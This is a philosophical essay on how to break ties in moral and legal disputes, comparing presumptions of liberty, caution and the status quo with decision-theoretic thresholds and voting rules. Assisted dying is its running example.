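Brennan and Freiman (2024) raise a different objection to Benn's case in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*. They argue that it shows at best the trivial point that if we specify that only one moral concern is relevant, there will be a presumption in favour of that concern. On the beach, only Alan's freedom is at stake, so Betty needs a reason to take it away.

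We can use the same method to support a presumption of equality. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave an example in his essay "Equality" (1956), in which someone has a cake to divide among ten people. If she gives each of them a tenth, nobody will ask her to justify it, but if she gives one person half, she will have to explain why. Benn himself defended such a presumption in *Social Principles and the Democratic State* (1959), where he and Richard Peters held that nobody has a claim to better treatment than anyone else until someone produces good grounds for it. The beach and cake examples don't show which presumption should prevail when liberty and equality conflict.

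The presumption of liberty often conflicts with a presumption of equality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996, revised February 2026), Rawls's default is that income and wealth are distributed equally, and inequalities need a justification. Robert Nozick replied with an example. Suppose everyone starts with equal wealth, and thousands of people each pay a dollar to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. He soon becomes rich, and the state can restore equality only by interfering with what people choose to do with their money. Someone who holds both presumptions must then decide which takes priority.

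Both speakers on assisted dying can also appeal to equality, each pointing to a difference in treatment that the other must justify. The speaker for permission can point out that many people can end their own lives, while a paralysed patient cannot do so without help. Her opponent can ask why a country tries to prevent suicide among the healthy but offers assistance to the sick, as though sick people's lives mattered less.

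A defender of Gaus might say that Brennan and Freiman misunderstand what a presumption is for. Suppose chips from Alan's pebbles are flying towards a sleeping child. Betty may now stop him, because the danger to the child is a good enough reason, and a presumption of liberty allows interference for such reasons. This reply is fair, but someone who rejected the presumption and simply weighed Alan's fun against the child's safety would reach the same verdict. The two views give different verdicts only when the reasons for and against interfering are evenly balanced. Benn's case contains no balanced reasons, so it cannot show that liberty should win a tie.

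Another argument for the presumption of liberty appeals to everyday morality, in which we presume that people may live as they see fit without asking permission. Jason Brennan himself made this argument in a 2016 essay, which the blogger DBx quotes in *Quotation of the Day 3558* (2021). The presumption seems to hold for most of what people do in a day. It holds less clearly for helping someone to die, since in everyday morality taking a life also needs a justification.

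In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols (2017) argue from consequences. Any set of moral rules leaves some cases uncovered, so people need a closure principle, which either allows whatever the rules do not forbid or forbids whatever they do not allow. In their experiments, people could learn either principle, depending on the kind of rules they were taught. Brennan and Freiman deny that these experiments support a presumption of liberty. But Gaus and Nichols also argue that a society which allows whatever it has not forbidden is better at exploring new circumstances, because its members can try things without waiting for a rule. This is a good reason to let people experiment with an invention that nobody has had time to think about. It helps less in settling a debate over a practice that both countries have already considered at length.

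Gaus and Nichols also discuss a charge of bias, which they attribute to Rainer Forst and Stephen Macedo and, in a similar form, to Quong. The critics object that a presumption of liberty lets Alan act without justifying his freedom to do so, while anyone who makes a claim of equality or justice has to argue for it.

### Peace as a default

Liberty Matters' *Finding Fault with the Default Theory* asks why liberty should be the default rather than stability, peace or justice. Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War, thought that keeping the peace mattered most and required people to obey the law. For him, obedience was the default, and people were free only where no law applied. He would have told citizens of both the country with the ban and its permissive neighbor to obey their own country's law.

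Liberals sometimes claim Hobbes as an ally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he asked why citizens owe the sovereign allegiance, which suggests he thought the sovereign's power needed justifying. Swan, in *Liberty*, observes that even authoritarians usually feel some pressure to argue that their restrictions promote virtue or protect important traditions. If nearly everyone feels this pressure, that is some evidence for a weak presumption. But even if a restriction needs some reason, it does not follow that it should lose when the reasons on each side are equally good.

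### Liberties of different weight

One might accept a presumption in favour of some liberties and not others. Powers, Faden and Saghai (2012), in *Liberty, Mill, and the Framework of Public Health Ethics*, argue that this was Mill's view. As they read *On Liberty*, Mill gave absolute protection to liberty of conscience and to a person's choices about her own body and mind. When conduct affected certain interests of other people, he presumed in favour of liberty but allowed those interests to outweigh it. He thought restrictions on trade were wrong only because they failed to produce the results their supporters wanted, so on this reading there is no moral presumption against rules about product labels or workplace safety.

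Powers and colleagues read Mill as concerned that people should direct their own lives. Choosing a religion or a career shapes a life much more than choosing a brand of soap. They therefore want to take "the thumb off the liberty end of the scale" when a public health law affects only ordinary market choices.

De Jasay's entry argues that complaining that the presumption protects trivial liberties along with vital ones is like complaining that an umbrella keeps the rain off ordinary people as well as great ones. Ranking liberties would also require giving someone the power to decide which are more important. The comparison isn't quite right, because protecting a trivial liberty can harm other people. If a factory's neighbours have to prove their case before the state will limit its smoke, they breathe the smoke in the meantime.

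The worry about power is more serious, but a public test can limit whoever ranks liberties. *What Are Basic Liberties?* finds such a test in Rawls. Under this test, a liberty is basic if people need it to develop and fully use their capacities to apply principles of justice to their society and to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Courts that review laws under a constitution also demand stronger reasons for restricting some liberties than others.

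The speaker for permission would argue that a patient's decision about her own death belongs among the choices Mill protects most strongly, since it concerns her own body and few decisions matter more to her. The opposing speaker would answer that the patient is asking a doctor to act, and that Mill allowed the state to keep registers of people who buy dangerous substances. Both could be partly right if the patient's choice deserves strong protection but the supply of the drug deserves none. That would help the speaker for permission argue against a total ban and help the opposing speaker argue for safeguards.

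### When both sides claim liberty

The judge also has to know which law restricts liberty. Liberty Matters objects that nobody can place the burden of proof on people who curtail liberty without first defining liberty, and that the people accused of curtailing it may reject the definition. Cato Unbound's *Out of the Armchair, into Indeterminacy* (2010) similarly argues that political disputes often depend on conflicting ideas of liberty, so an appeal to liberty cannot settle them.

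The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several conceptions of liberty. On Berlin's negative conception, I am unfree when other people deliberately stop me from doing what I could otherwise do. The ban stops the patient and any doctor willing to help her, whereas the permissive law forces neither of them to do anything. This definition therefore favours the speaker for permission.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Thomas Hill Green thought a person could also be made unfree by something in herself, such as an alcoholic's craving. The speaker for prohibition can argue that despair may do the same to a dying patient. The speaker for permission can reply that many patients ask to die after long, calm reflection, and that these patients are directing their own lives. Philip Pettit, a contemporary philosopher, defends a third idea, that a person is unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over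 her, even if he never uses it. A patient who depends on her children for care may be unfree in this sense before any of them has mentioned assisted dying. But under the ban, a doctor may also have arbitrary power over her, since he can decide, without explaining himself, how much pain relief to give her.

The speaker for prohibition can also draw on Mill. *On Liberty* denies that a man may sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his future freedom, and death also ends a person's freedom. The speaker for permission can answer that a slave has to go on living under someone else's control, while her patient will die soon whatever the law says and wants only to choose how. If the judge uses Berlin's definition, the speaker for permission will win a drawn debate in both countries. If he uses Pettit's, he first has to find out how much power relatives and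 doctors have over the patients who ask.

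## Arguments for and against a presumption of caution

Under a presumption of caution, people should avoid an act that may be seriously wrong until someone shows that it isn't. A judge who finds both sides of a debate on assisted dying equally persuasive might reason that a doctor who helps a patient to die may be doing something very wrong, and so forbid it. A presumption of liberty would lead the same judge to permit it. But supporters of assisted dying can also appeal to caution, because it may be seriously wrong to make a patient endure a death she has begged to avoid.

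### Probabilism and its rivals

From the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, Catholic theologians argued over what a person may do when it is doubtful whether a moral law forbids an act. Priests needed an answer because they had to advise people in confession on matters that divided the experts. The theologians called an opinion "probable" if it had good reasons or competent authorities behind it. As Schuessler explains in *Probabilitas* (2026), an opinion and its opposite could therefore both be probable. The opinion that favoured the law over liberty was the "safe" one, because someone who obeys a law that turns out not to exist has not sinned.

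Earlier theologians had generally told people to follow either the more probable opinion or the safer one. In the late 1570s Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican friar who taught at Salamanca, held that a person may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite one is more probable. Most Catholic theologians soon accepted his view, which became known as probabilism. Opposition grew from the 1640s, and by the eighteenth century there were five main positions, which differed over how much support an opinion in favour of liberty needs:

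| System | When a person may follow the opinion that favours liberty |
|---|---|
| Laxism | When it has even slight support |
| Probabilism | When it has solid support, even if the opposite opinion has more |
| Aequiprobabilism | When the two have about equal support and the doubt is whether a law exists, but not when the doubt is whether an existing law has lapsed |
| Probabiliorism | Only when it is more probable than the opposite opinion |
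| Tutiorism | Only when it is certain or almost certain |

Suppose a doctor finds the arguments for and against helping a patient to die equally strong. Probabilism would ordinarily let her help. According to the encyclopedia entry *Probabiliorism*, a probabiliorist has to follow the law when the opinions are about equal, so a probabiliorist doctor would have to refuse. Probabiliorism is therefore a presumption of caution with a fairly low standard of proof, and tutiorism is one with a very high standard. Probabilism lets the doctor help even if she thinks the case against helping is somewhat stronger, so it does more than break ties in favour of liberty.

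Probabilists did not let people resolve the same doubt in opposite ways for convenience. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism* gives the example of a priest who may not eat meat on Friday and is unsure whether the day is over. If he eats meat because Friday may have ended, he cannot also put off Friday's last prayers because it may not have ended.

### Doubtful laws and possession

Probabilists relied on the maxim that a doubtful law does not bind. They compared moral laws with the laws of a state, which bind people only once the ruler has announced them. They argued that if respectable experts disagree about whether God forbids something, God has not made the prohibition clear enough to create a duty. Aequiprobabilists replied that the disagreement shows only that the law has *probably* not been announced clearly enough. They said the probabilists were assuming their conclusion, because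 the dispute was about whether such a law binds anyone. They accepted the maxim only when the reasons for and against the law were about equal.

Both groups also used a maxim from property disputes, that in cases of doubt the possessor has the stronger position. Whately later used the same idea to defend the status quo. To apply the maxim to moral questions, theologians had to decide whether liberty or the law was in possession. Probabilists held that liberty always was, because, as Bible Portal puts their argument, the will naturally possesses its liberty and a doubtful law has no claim on it. Aequiprobabilists thought it depended on the doubt. A monk who is unsure whether his order ever required him to fast on Wednesdays may eat, because liberty is in possession. If he knows that it did but is unsure whether the rule has lapsed, the rule is in possession and he must fast.

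Both speakers on assisted dying could use the aequiprobabilist version. They agree that morality forbids killing. The speaker for prohibition can say that the only doubt is whether this rule gives way when a patient asks to die, so the rule is in possession. The speaker for permission can say that the rule only ever covered killing people who want to live, and that the doubt is whether any rule covers a patient who wants to die, so liberty is in possession. The judge cannot use the maxim to decide which description is right.

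Islamic jurists have a similar principle, *istishab*, or the presumption of continuity, by which whatever was true before is presumed to remain true until there is evidence that it has changed. A Muslim who has washed for prayer does not have to wash again because he wonders whether something has made him impure. The principle favours liberty where no rule exists, so nobody has to say a sixth daily prayer until someone proves that it is a duty. But it favours any rule that already exists, so it resembles aequiprobabilism more than probabilism. Most jurists also presume that useful things are permitted and harmful things forbidden. That would not help with assisted dying, since the speakers disagree about whether it is a benefit or a harm. Some Hanafi jurists refused to treat the presumption of continuity as evidence at all, much as Whately denied that a presumption makes anything more probable.

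### Pascal's attack and the papal condemnations

Pascal ridiculed probabilism in *The Provincial Letters*. In a letter of March 1656, he describes a conversation with a friendly Jesuit, who explains that "a single very grave doctor may render an opinion probable". If two learned men contradict each other, both opinions are probable, and a person can choose whichever suits him. In the next letter, the Jesuit adds that new opinions become probable over time. The theologian Caramuel had praised a colleague for making opinions probable that had not been so before, so that people who followed them no longer sinned.

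Pascal criticized the low threshold for calling an opinion probable. Probabilists could reply that he had picked their most careless writers. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, the prevailing view among them was that five or six theologians notable for prudence and learning had to have reached the opinion independently, though one of exceptional authority could be enough. This is a better rule, but it would do little to settle a modern dispute over values such as assisted dying, because either side could easily find six learned people who agreed with it.

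The popes condemned the systems at both extremes. In 1679 Innocent XI condemned a list of propositions, reproduced in Catholic Fidelity's *sources of catholic dogma 1100-1200*, that included the laxist claim that we always act prudently when we rely on a probability, however slight. In 1690 Alexander VIII condemned the strict tutiorist claim that we may not follow even the most probable of probable opinions. Innocent preferred probabiliorism, and in 1680 he ordered the Jesuits to let their members defend it, but Catholic Bridge's *Christian Moral Principles* notes that the Holy See continued to allow both it and probabilism. The popes rejected relying on a slight probability and requiring certainty, but they did not set a threshold between the two.

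Innocent also condemned the proposition that a judge may decide a case by the less probable opinion. Probabilism was a rule for a person's own conduct, and it had exceptions even there. A probabilist could not use a merely probable opinion to override someone else's established rights and, according to Schuessler, had to take the safer course if there was a great risk to body or soul. The speaker for prohibition would say that assisted dying falls under both exceptions because it ends a life. The speaker for permission would answer that the right to life belongs to the patient, who is free to give it up, and that a painful death is also a great harm to the body.

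The exceptions did not always protect people. Schuessler reports that the jurist Juan de Solórzano used probabilism in 1648 to justify Spain's continued presence in the Americas. He used a respectable opinion in favour of liberty to defend the colonisers' liberty to rule other people. This is a serious objection to any rule that lets someone resolve a moral doubt in her own favour when others will suffer from her mistake.

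### Weighing the risk of doing wrong

Followers of all these systems asked how well supported an opinion was. In ordinary cases, tutiorists and probabilists did not ask how bad the act would be if it were wrong, or what a person would lose by avoiding it. Compensationists, whose system came later and was much less popular, considered both. They held that a person who wants to do something that may be forbidden needs a reason proportionate to both the gravity of the law and the probability that it exists. Modern philosophers who write about moral risk reason in much the same way.

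The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012) illustrates the case for caution with driving. We should not speed round a blind corner, even though we probably won't hit anyone, because we might, and that would be terrible. The same reasoning may apply to moral uncertainty. If there is a reasonable chance that an act is gravely wrong, and we would give up little by avoiding it, we may have to avoid it even though it is probably permissible.

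In *Abortion and Moral Risk*, the philosopher Dan Moller applies this argument to abortion. Innocent XI's list of 1679 had already included the claim that a foetus probably has no rational soul before birth, so that no abortion is homicide, but Moller's argument does not depend on souls. He considers someone who has examined every argument she knows against abortion and concluded that they all fail. Philosophers often make mistakes about difficult questions, so one of those arguments may still be sound. Moller concludes that this risk is itself a moral reason against abortion, and that it remains even after she has rejected the arguments.

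He does not think that the reason is always decisive, and he thinks conservatives who say that the risk rules out abortion in general are also mistaken. This seems right, because continuing an unwanted pregnancy is a heavy burden, and the risk has to be weighed against it. There may also be moral risk on the other side. A woman deciding for herself may be confident that continuing the pregnancy would not be wrong, but a legislature that forbids her to end it cannot be so confident, because forcing a woman to give birth may be a grave wrong. An argument that is fairly strong as advice to an individual can therefore be much weaker as a reason for a law.

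A doctor who doubts whether she may help a patient to die can decline. In a country that allows assisted dying, declining avoids the risk of wrongful killing and places a fairly small burden on the patient, who can usually ask another doctor. In a country that bans assisted dying, the legislature has made that choice for every doctor, so the patient has nobody else to ask.

The argument from moral risk also differs from a default, because the judge considers it while weighing the two cases. As with the drawbacks of changing the law, he should not count it again to break a tie. To weigh it, he must estimate how grave the wrong would be. The speakers disagree about that too, so he may be as undecided about the size of the risks as he was about the original question.

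### Animals that may be able to suffer

The argument is easier to apply when the moral doubt depends on a fact. For example, whether it is wrong to boil lobsters alive probably depends on whether they can feel pain. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed a standard for how much evidence a government should need before it protects animals that might feel pain.

Birch (2017), in *Animal Sentience and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that when animals may be suffering badly, a lack of full scientific certainty about whether they are sentient is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Sentience here means the capacity to have experiences such as pain. He then sets a threshold. The law should protect all the animals in an order, a biological group such as the one that contains crabs, lobsters and shrimps, if

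- experiments that meet normal scientific standards have found statistically significant evidence
- of at least one credible indicator of sentience
- in at least one species of that order.

For example, the biologists Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave a less preferred type of shell, which suggests they were weighing the shock against the shell's value instead of responding by reflex. Under Birch's rule, one such finding can be enough to justify protecting a whole order.

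The rule still places the first burden on those who want protection, who have to produce the experiment. But they do not have to prove that the animals are sentient, and someone who wants to keep boiling lobsters cannot win just by pointing out that nobody knows. Critics can object that one indicator in one species is weak evidence about thousands of others. Birch answers that testing every species would take far too long, and that wrongly protecting some animals that feel nothing does little harm compared with the suffering that wrongly ignoring the others might allow. That seems plausible for a rule about how to kill lobsters humanely, but less so for a rule that closed a fishery on which a poor town depended.

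In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch defines the threshold differently. An animal is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify risks to the animal's welfare and design precautions against them. Once an animal reaches this threshold, the government must still consider which precautions would be proportionate. Birch would give assemblies of ordinary citizens a large part in that judgment, because it depends on values as well as science.

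If we applied the same two steps to assisted dying, credible evidence that relatives had pressured some patients would require the permissive country to consider better safeguards, but would not automatically require a ban. Credible evidence that patients were dying in pain that no drug relieved would require the country with the ban to consider exceptions. Birch's framework requires each country to take the other's worry seriously, but it does not specify how much pain would justify how much pressure.

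### Keeping options open

Another argument for caution is that we can correct some mistakes and not others. When we are unsure which of two options is right, we can choose the one we could undo if we learned that we were wrong. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping the ability to change course can be worth giving up some expected benefit. They were writing about development that destroys a natural environment, but the reasoning also applies to moral doubt.

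Suppose a hospital holds the only tissue sample from a patient who has died, and a useful test would destroy it. Nobody is sure whether the patient consented, and the chances are even. Testing is worth 100 if she did, and the wrong of testing without consent counts as a loss of 80. Searching the records would settle the matter but would delay the test, at a cost of 10. The expected values are:

- Test now: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−80) = 10
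- Never test: 0
- Search first, and test only if she consented: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 40

If the hospital could choose only between testing now and never testing, it should test. But searching first is better still, because the hospital can then avoid the wrong and keep the benefit. Keeping that option open would justify a loss of up to 40 from delay, and the actual loss is only 10.

This result depends on the hospital learning something during the delay. If a fire had destroyed the records, the hospital would learn nothing, and waiting before testing would be worth 10 − 10 = 0. Many disputes over values are more like this case. The speaker for prohibition can ask the legislature to wait another five years, and she may hope for better evidence about pressure from relatives, but she has less reason to expect the delay to show whether it is ever permissible for doctors to help end a life.

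The argument is stronger for a single patient. If she waits, she can still choose to die next month, whereas death is irreversible. A fortnight's delay may show that her wish was a passing response to bad news, or that a different drug relieves her pain. This is a good reason to require a waiting period. But some patients will spend the fortnight in agony, and others will lose the option the delay was meant to preserve because they become too confused to make a valid request. A ban also does irreversible harm to patients who spend their final weeks in pain because of it.

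Repealing either law would not undo what happened while it was in force. Parliament could legalise assisted dying for five years, after which the law would expire unless renewed. The speaker for permission would see this as a reversible experiment. Her opponent could answer that patients' deaths during the experiment could not be reversed, and that doctors who had come to accept the practice might not easily give it up.

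Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, points out that every decision is irreversible in one sense, since someone who plays tennis at eleven in the morning can never spend that hour differently. Anyone who argues for caution on the grounds of irreversibility must therefore explain which losses are serious enough to matter. He accepts that it is often worth giving something up to keep options open, but only after considering what the sacrifice achieves and what else may be lost for good. Both speakers could accept this and still disagree about whether a lost life is worse than a terrible death.

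### Risks on both sides

Sunstein's main objection, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is to precaution in general. He argues that a strong rule against taking risks gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Testing new medicines for years before approving them protects people from dangerous drugs, but some patients die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. A rule that forbids any step that might cause serious harm would forbid both early approval and delay.

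He thinks the rule seems to give guidance because people notice only some of the risks. They pay more attention to losing what they are used to than to missing benefits they have never had. If he is right, a supposed presumption of caution may often be a presumption in favour of the status quo. The judge in the country with the ban would notice the deaths that legalisation might cause, while his counterpart across the border would notice the suffering a new ban might cause. People also tend to judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions, which could make a ban look like the cautious choice in either country.

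One reply is that in some cases only one option carries a serious moral risk. Many people think it may be wrong to eat animals, but hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to eat lentils instead. Someone who likes both can take the safer course and eat the lentils, because caution gives her no reason to eat the animal. The reply works well for private choices of this kind, but it is harder to use in debates about the law, since a law that makes everyone take the safer course restricts people who disagree, which may also be wrong.

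Defenders of caution can also limit it to risks that pass some threshold of evidence and seriousness, as Birch does. They need some such limit, because unlimited caution would forbid nearly everything. In 1679, for example, Innocent XI condemned the proposition that a lender may ask for extra repayment because money now is worth more than money later. A modern tutiorist who gave weight to every serious moral authority might have to close her savings account, because it pays interest. Probabilists made a similar complaint about the stricter systems. They argued that if we must always do what is most likely to conform to the moral law, we must follow the safe opinion until we are nearly certain that the law does not apply, which is the position Alexander VIII condemned.

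A threshold solves this problem only if people agree where to put it. The speaker for prohibition may think that a small chance of wrongful killing justifies a ban, but that patients' suffering should count only when good palliative care has failed. The speaker for permission may think that preventable agony justifies legalisation, but that pressure from relatives should count only with proof that it has led to deaths. Caution requires a ban in both countries if the judge adopts the first pair of thresholds, and requires both to let the patient choose if he adopts the second.

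## What the mathematics of thresholds and ties shows

Decision theory gives a formula for calculating a threshold from how bad each of the two possible errors would be. The calculation is short, but someone has to decide how bad each error is, and the two speakers on assisted dying would disagree about that. Voting theory addresses the related problem of what to do when several judges divide evenly.

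### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the judge's probability that legalising assisted dying is right. Let a be the cost of wrongly legalising it and b the cost of wrongly banning it, and suppose that the right law costs nothing. If the judge legalises, he is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)a. If he bans, the expected cost is pb. Leaving aside the option of waiting for more evidence, he should legalise when

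(1 − p)a < pb.

Adding pa to both sides gives a < p(a + b), and therefore

p > a/(a + b).

Suppose the judge thinks legalising is probably right and puts p at 0.6. His verdict then depends on which error he thinks is worse:

| Costs | Threshold | Expected cost of legalising | Expected cost of banning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3, b = 1 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Ban |
| a = 1, b = 3 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.8 | Legalise |

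These two thresholds give opposite verdicts whenever p is between 0.25 and 0.75. If judges' probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the choice of threshold would decide half of all debates. It would decide a larger share of close debates, because a judge who finds both speakers persuasive usually has a p near 0.5.

The formula does not include the existing law, so a judge who used it would reach the same verdict in both countries. We can include the law by adding a cost c for changing it. The country with the ban should then legalise only if p is above (a + c)/(a + b), and the other country should bring back a ban only if p is below (a − c)/(a + b). If a and b are both 1 and c is 0.1, these thresholds are 0.55 and 0.45. A status-quo default based on the cost of change would therefore protect the existing law only when p falls in a narrow band, which shrinks as the moral stakes grow.

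The legal scholar John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to trials in 1968. In the version given in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a jury should convict if the probability of guilt, P, satisfies

P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di),

where Dg is the disutility, or badness, of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the disutility of convicting an innocent one. This is the formula above with Di in place of a and Dg in place of b. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury needs a probability above 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two errors are equally bad, it needs only more than 0.5, which is the usual standard in civil cases.

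Kaplan did not want courts to give jurors a single numerical threshold, partly because how bad an error is depends on the crime and even on the defendant. But he did not want jurors to consider everything that might affect that judgment either. He approved of withholding a defendant's criminal record, in case it led them to convict an innocent man, yet he thought they should know about any mandatory minimum sentence. MIT OpenCourseWare suggests that these views are inconsistent. Someone designing a debate can likewise let each judge decide how bad the errors are, or set one threshold for everybody and so impose her own view.

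The course notes also point out that a criminal court can decline to punish anyone, but a civil court deciding who pays for an accident has to leave the loss with somebody. A legislature deciding on assisted dying is more like the civil court, because some people may suffer wrongly whether it allows or bans the practice. It therefore has reason to count both errors, though they need not be equally bad.

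### Whose costs?

The speakers disagree about which error is worse, so the speaker for prohibition would make *a* larger than *b*, and the speaker for permission would make *b* larger. A judge who takes *a* and *b* from either speaker has accepted part of that speaker's case before applying the formula.

He could set a equal to b, but that is also a moral claim, and both speakers reject it. He could instead average their figures. If one speaker gives a = 3 and b = 1 and the other gives a = 1 and b = 3, both averages are 2 and the threshold is 0.5. But each speaker's threshold depends only on the ratio of a to b, so the speaker for permission could just as well have given a = 10 and b = 30. The averages would then be a = 6.5 and b = 15.5, and the threshold would fall to about 0.30. A judge with a p of 0.4 would ban assisted dying on the first calculation and legalise it on the second, though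 neither speaker had changed her view. To average properly, he needs a unit of moral cost that both speakers accept, and it is hard to see where he would get one.

### Can the judge just report a probability?

Values affect the standard of proof for factual claims too. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid this. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

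By the same reasoning, the speakers may need different amounts of evidence before they accept that safeguards protect patients from their relatives. Suppose a study finds that the safeguards probably do. Even if both speakers read the data correctly, the speaker for permission may accept the finding while her opponent, who thinks more harm would follow if it were wrong, asks for a larger study.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs a higher probability that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate monkeys. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, she may give one of them the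 wrong advice, but both can use the same probability.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that accepting that hypothesis is no more a scientist's job than accepting any other, though he admitted that the difficulties with his view might be fatal to it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks Rudner's critics were right about his original argument. But she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

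Even if Jeffrey is right about science, a judge cannot settle a debate about the law by reporting a probability. If he announced that legalising assisted dying is right with probability 0.6, the legislature would still have to choose a threshold, and so make the value judgment itself. The doctor and the vet can use different thresholds because they make separate decisions, but the two speakers have to live under one law. The speaker for permission might say that legalisation solves this problem, since each patient could then apply her own threshold. Her opponent would object that he is worried about other people, and that he cannot protect them by making a choice for himself.

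Another judge might say that moral claims don't have probabilities. He could use the minimax rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for cases where we cannot assign probabilities, and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of legalising is a loss of a and the worst result of banning is a loss of b, so he would ban if a is larger and legalise if b is larger, however good the arguments on the other side. Jeffrey calls this extreme pessimism, because someone who follows the rule acts as if nature were trying to hurt him. Jeffrey accepts that maximum caution is sometimes sensible, but says we lack an account of when. The rule also still depends on a and b, which the speakers disagree about.

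### Two judges who disagree

Suppose we avoid costs and probabilities altogether and let several judges vote. We might hope to find a rule that favours neither side. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that for two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

1. **Decisiveness.** Every combination of votes has exactly one result, and a declared tie counts as a result.
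2. **Anonymity.** Only the number of votes for each option matters, and not who cast them.
3. **Neutrality.** If every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
4. **Positive responsiveness.** If an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, it wins.

Hansen's slides (2009) give examples of rules that each violate only one of May's conditions. Counting one person's vote twice violates anonymity. Requiring twice as many votes for a proposal as against it violates neutrality. Declaring a tie unless the group is unanimous violates positive responsiveness, because one new supporter may not be enough to break the tie.

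The conditions of May's theorem require a tie when the votes divide equally. An example with two judges shows why. Let L be a vote to legalise, B a vote to ban, and f(L, B) the result when the first judge votes to legalise and the second to ban. Suppose the rule always picks a winner, and that here it picks L. Now let the judges exchange votes.

- If the rule treats the judges alike, then f(B, L) = L, because each option still has one vote.
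- If the rule treats the options alike, then f(B, L) = B, because both judges have switched sides.

The result cannot be both L and B. Assuming instead that f(L, B) is B leads to the same contradiction. So no rule based only on the two votes can treat the judges alike, treat the options alike and always pick a winner. The same argument applies to any number of judges who split equally.

A country could appoint a third judge. With an odd number of judges and no abstentions, a majority vote always produces a winner. This resolves a split between judges, but it doesn't help a judge who is undecided, and the third judge may be undecided too.

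Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, found that some even panels can also avoid ties if we accept a weaker kind of equality. They describe a rule for six voters that uses a list of ten groups of three, any two of which share a member. An option wins if everyone in at least one of these groups votes for it. When the panel splits three against three, exactly one side is on the list, so there is always a winner. All six voters have the same influence, and the rule favours neither option.

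If influence means the chance that a voter changes the result when everyone else votes at random, such rules exist for every number of voters except two, four and eight. This solution is ingenious, but three judges on the losing side might reasonably ask why the list included the other three instead of them.

### Ties, casting votes, lotteries and defaults

When two judges disagree, we have to give up one of the three requirements. We can declare a tie, which is possible for a debating society but not for a country choosing a law. We can give one judge a casting vote, which treats the judges unequally. Or we can choose a default, which treats the options unequally. According to *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), legislatures use majority rule with the status quo as the tie-breaker. This treats every legislator alike but gives the existing law an advantage.

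A lottery avoids the contradiction because the votes alone no longer determine the result. With a fair coin, each option still has an even chance of winning if the judges exchange votes, so the coin favours neither judge and neither option.

Both speakers might still object to the coin. Suppose p is 0.5 and the speaker for prohibition sets the losses at a = 3 and b = 1. By her figures, a ban has an expected loss of 0.5 and legalising has an expected loss of 1.5, so a coin toss has an expected loss of 1. The speaker for permission reverses the losses, so her figures are 0.5 for legalising, 1.5 for a ban and 1 for the coin. Each therefore prefers her own law to the coin and the coin to her opponent's law. This makes the coin a reasonable compromise between two people who would otherwise have to argue over the default. But if it landed on tails, the judge would have to tell a dying patient that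 she may not have help because of a coin toss, and many people would want a better reason.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) extends the impossibility result beyond voting. Suppose three football teams finish level on points. Each has beaten one of the others by the same margin, and their results against everyone else are identical. Relabelling the three teams in a circle would leave the record unchanged, so no calculation from the record can fairly put one of them first. Feys proves that in such cases we must either leave the tie or bring in outside information, such as a coin toss, a draw made before the contest or the alphabetical order of the names.

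A judge who looks beyond the votes on assisted dying can break a tie without tossing a coin, because the two options differ in several ways. One is already the law. Permitting assisted dying lets doctors help to end lives, while prohibiting it restricts what patients and doctors may do. These differences correspond roughly to the arguments for the status quo, caution and liberty, and the theorem gives the judge no reason to use one instead of another.

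### How a supermajority works as a burden

A supermajority rule gives one option an advantage even when the votes are not tied. Imagine a panel of 11 judges, each equally likely to vote for or against a proposal and each voting independently. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 equally likely combinations of votes. In 165 of them exactly 8 judges vote in favour, in 55 exactly 9 do, in 11 exactly 10 do, and in 1 all of them do. If the proposal needs 8 votes, it therefore passes in 232 combinations out of 2,048, or about 11% of the time. Other requirements give these results:

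| Votes needed | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|
| 6 (simple majority) | 50% |
| 7 | 27% |
| 8 | 11% |
| 9 | 3% |
| 11 (unanimity) | 0.05% |

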